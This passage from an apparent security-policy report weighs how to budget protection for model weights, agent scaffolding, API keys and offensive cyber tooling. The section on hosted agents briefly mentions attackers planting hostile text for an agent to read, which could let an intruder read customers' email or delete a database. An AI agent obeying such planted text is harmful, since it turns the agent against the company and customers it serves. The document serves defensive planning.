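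In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) declared the question of restricting Mythos settled. That was probably too early for exploit-building, since in July Kimi K3 still couldn't use any of the browser flaws to run its own code. A developer should compare its model with open-weight ones on the task it worries about.

Concentrating on weights is also practical. Few people need direct access to them, as Brundage points out, so locking them away disrupts a developer's work less than trying to stop researchers from discussing their methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable weight security as a requirement for protecting know-how too, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to develop them.

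Account checks and monitoring should come next, or ahead of weight security if the main concern is criminals who can't run a large model themselves. Private scaffolding for research or finding bugs should get ordinary confidentiality, with stricter controls for any part that outsiders would struggle to reproduce. For the harness that customers install, the developer should spend money on protecting updates from tampering and very little on secrecy.

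### A company building agents on a hosted model

A company that rents its model has no weights to protect. Its components are its prompts and tools, the keys it uses to reach the model, and the passwords and data its agents can use. The most likely attackers are a thief who wants a working key and someone who plants hostile text for an agent to read.

The formula is less useful here because the harms aren't equal. A rival who copies the company's prompts may take some of its business, while an intruder who controls its agent could read customers' email or delete a database. The company should estimate those losses in money and put most of its budget into narrow permissions, isolation and checks on risky actions.

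Stolen keys fit the formula better. A thief can use the hosted model at the company's expense and under its name. If the provider has approved the company for security work, the thief may also get a model that refuses fewer requests. The company can revoke a stolen key, which it can't do with stolen weights, so spending limits and alerts may be worth more than another barrier to theft. Keys that expire after a few hours would limit the damage even if nobody noticed the theft.

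Keeping the scaffolding secret should be the last priority in the budget, unless the company has specialist procedures that are hard to infer from its product. Lyu and colleagues copied well-defined skills from hosted agents in about an hour each, so a large budget for hiding skills like these would probably be wasted.

### A government agency with private attack scaffolding

Heavy protection of scaffolding is most justified for an agency that has built its own system for breaking into networks. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the complete system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. The company is a government contractor with an interest in selling such work, but its description fits this agency well.

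If the agency uses an open-weight model, keeping those weights secret has no benefit. The agency still has to protect its copy from tampering, and any version it has trained further could be worth keeping secret. Tailoring the scaffolding to a public model doesn't stop a thief from using the scaffolding, since the thief can download the same model.

The value of the scaffolding depends on who steals it. A rival government may already have a comparable system, so it could gain little. A criminal group might gain much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a thief who can't use stolen know-how can still sell it to someone who can, so the agency should consider likely buyers as well as thieves.

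The months of advantage also differ between parts of the system. Methods for coordinating a long attack might remain useful for a year, while an exploit loses much of its value when the software's developer fixes the flaw. The agency could apply Gundlach and colleagues' suggestion about restricted tools by keeping its exploits and target information on a separate, closely guarded service that the scaffolding contacts when needed. A thief who copied only the scaffolding would then get less, but the system would stop working properly whenever it lost contact with that service.

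### Signs of a bad estimate

An uplift figure is suspect if it assumes the attacker's fallback is unrealistically weak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools and other models. Estimates of how much scaffolding helps have the same problem. In the leaderboard data that *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of 500 tasks across nine scaffolds. That range is almost 30 percentage points, but an attacker denied the best scaffold would use the next best one available, not the worst.

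Small uplifts may be due entirely to chance. The same data include five cases in which someone submitted the same model and scaffold more than once. The scores differed by a median of 5.4 points, and in one case by 23. Basing a budget on an uplift of 5 points therefore requires repeated tests first.

Lag figures go out of date quickly, as the fall in AISI's cyber estimate since 2025 shows. The lag also varies between models. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out and Amazon's Ergo was 175. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage, but this estimate isn't based on a measured lag. Using two years instead of six months in the worked example would raise the benefit of weight security from 30 to 120. A longer period might be right for a state that uses the model to speed up its own research, but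 whoever sets the budget should then explain how that would happen.

Adding up separate uplifts, such as the 50 and 30 points in the worked example, can count the same capability twice. Comparing only total scores can lead to the opposite mistake, overlooking capability that a second scaffold adds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds but got different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. It must therefore have solved six tasks in each scaffold that it didn't solve in the other, and an attacker with both could have solved 38. Some of those differences were probably due to chance, but the second scaffold might still add capability.

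The hardest number to estimate is usually how much a measure lowers the probability of loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no reliable record of how often it happens. Organisations have to rely on expert judgement and on tests in which hired attackers try to get in. They should therefore check how wrong the estimate could be before the decision changes. In the starting case, weight security is estimated to lower the chance of theft by 10 percentage points, and it stays ahead unless the true figure is below 1 point. When the scaffolding takes six months to rebuild, raising the estimate from 10 points to 12 is enough to produce a tie, so the calculation gives no good reason to prefer either measure.

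Other mistakes are visible in the budget itself. A developer may be paying to guard an old model as strictly as its newest one, or to hide scaffolding code that its customers already have. It may spend heavily on protecting its weights but barely check who opens an account. If the allocation hasn't changed since the last strong open-weight release, the developer should at least re-estimate how many months a thief would gain by stealing the weights.
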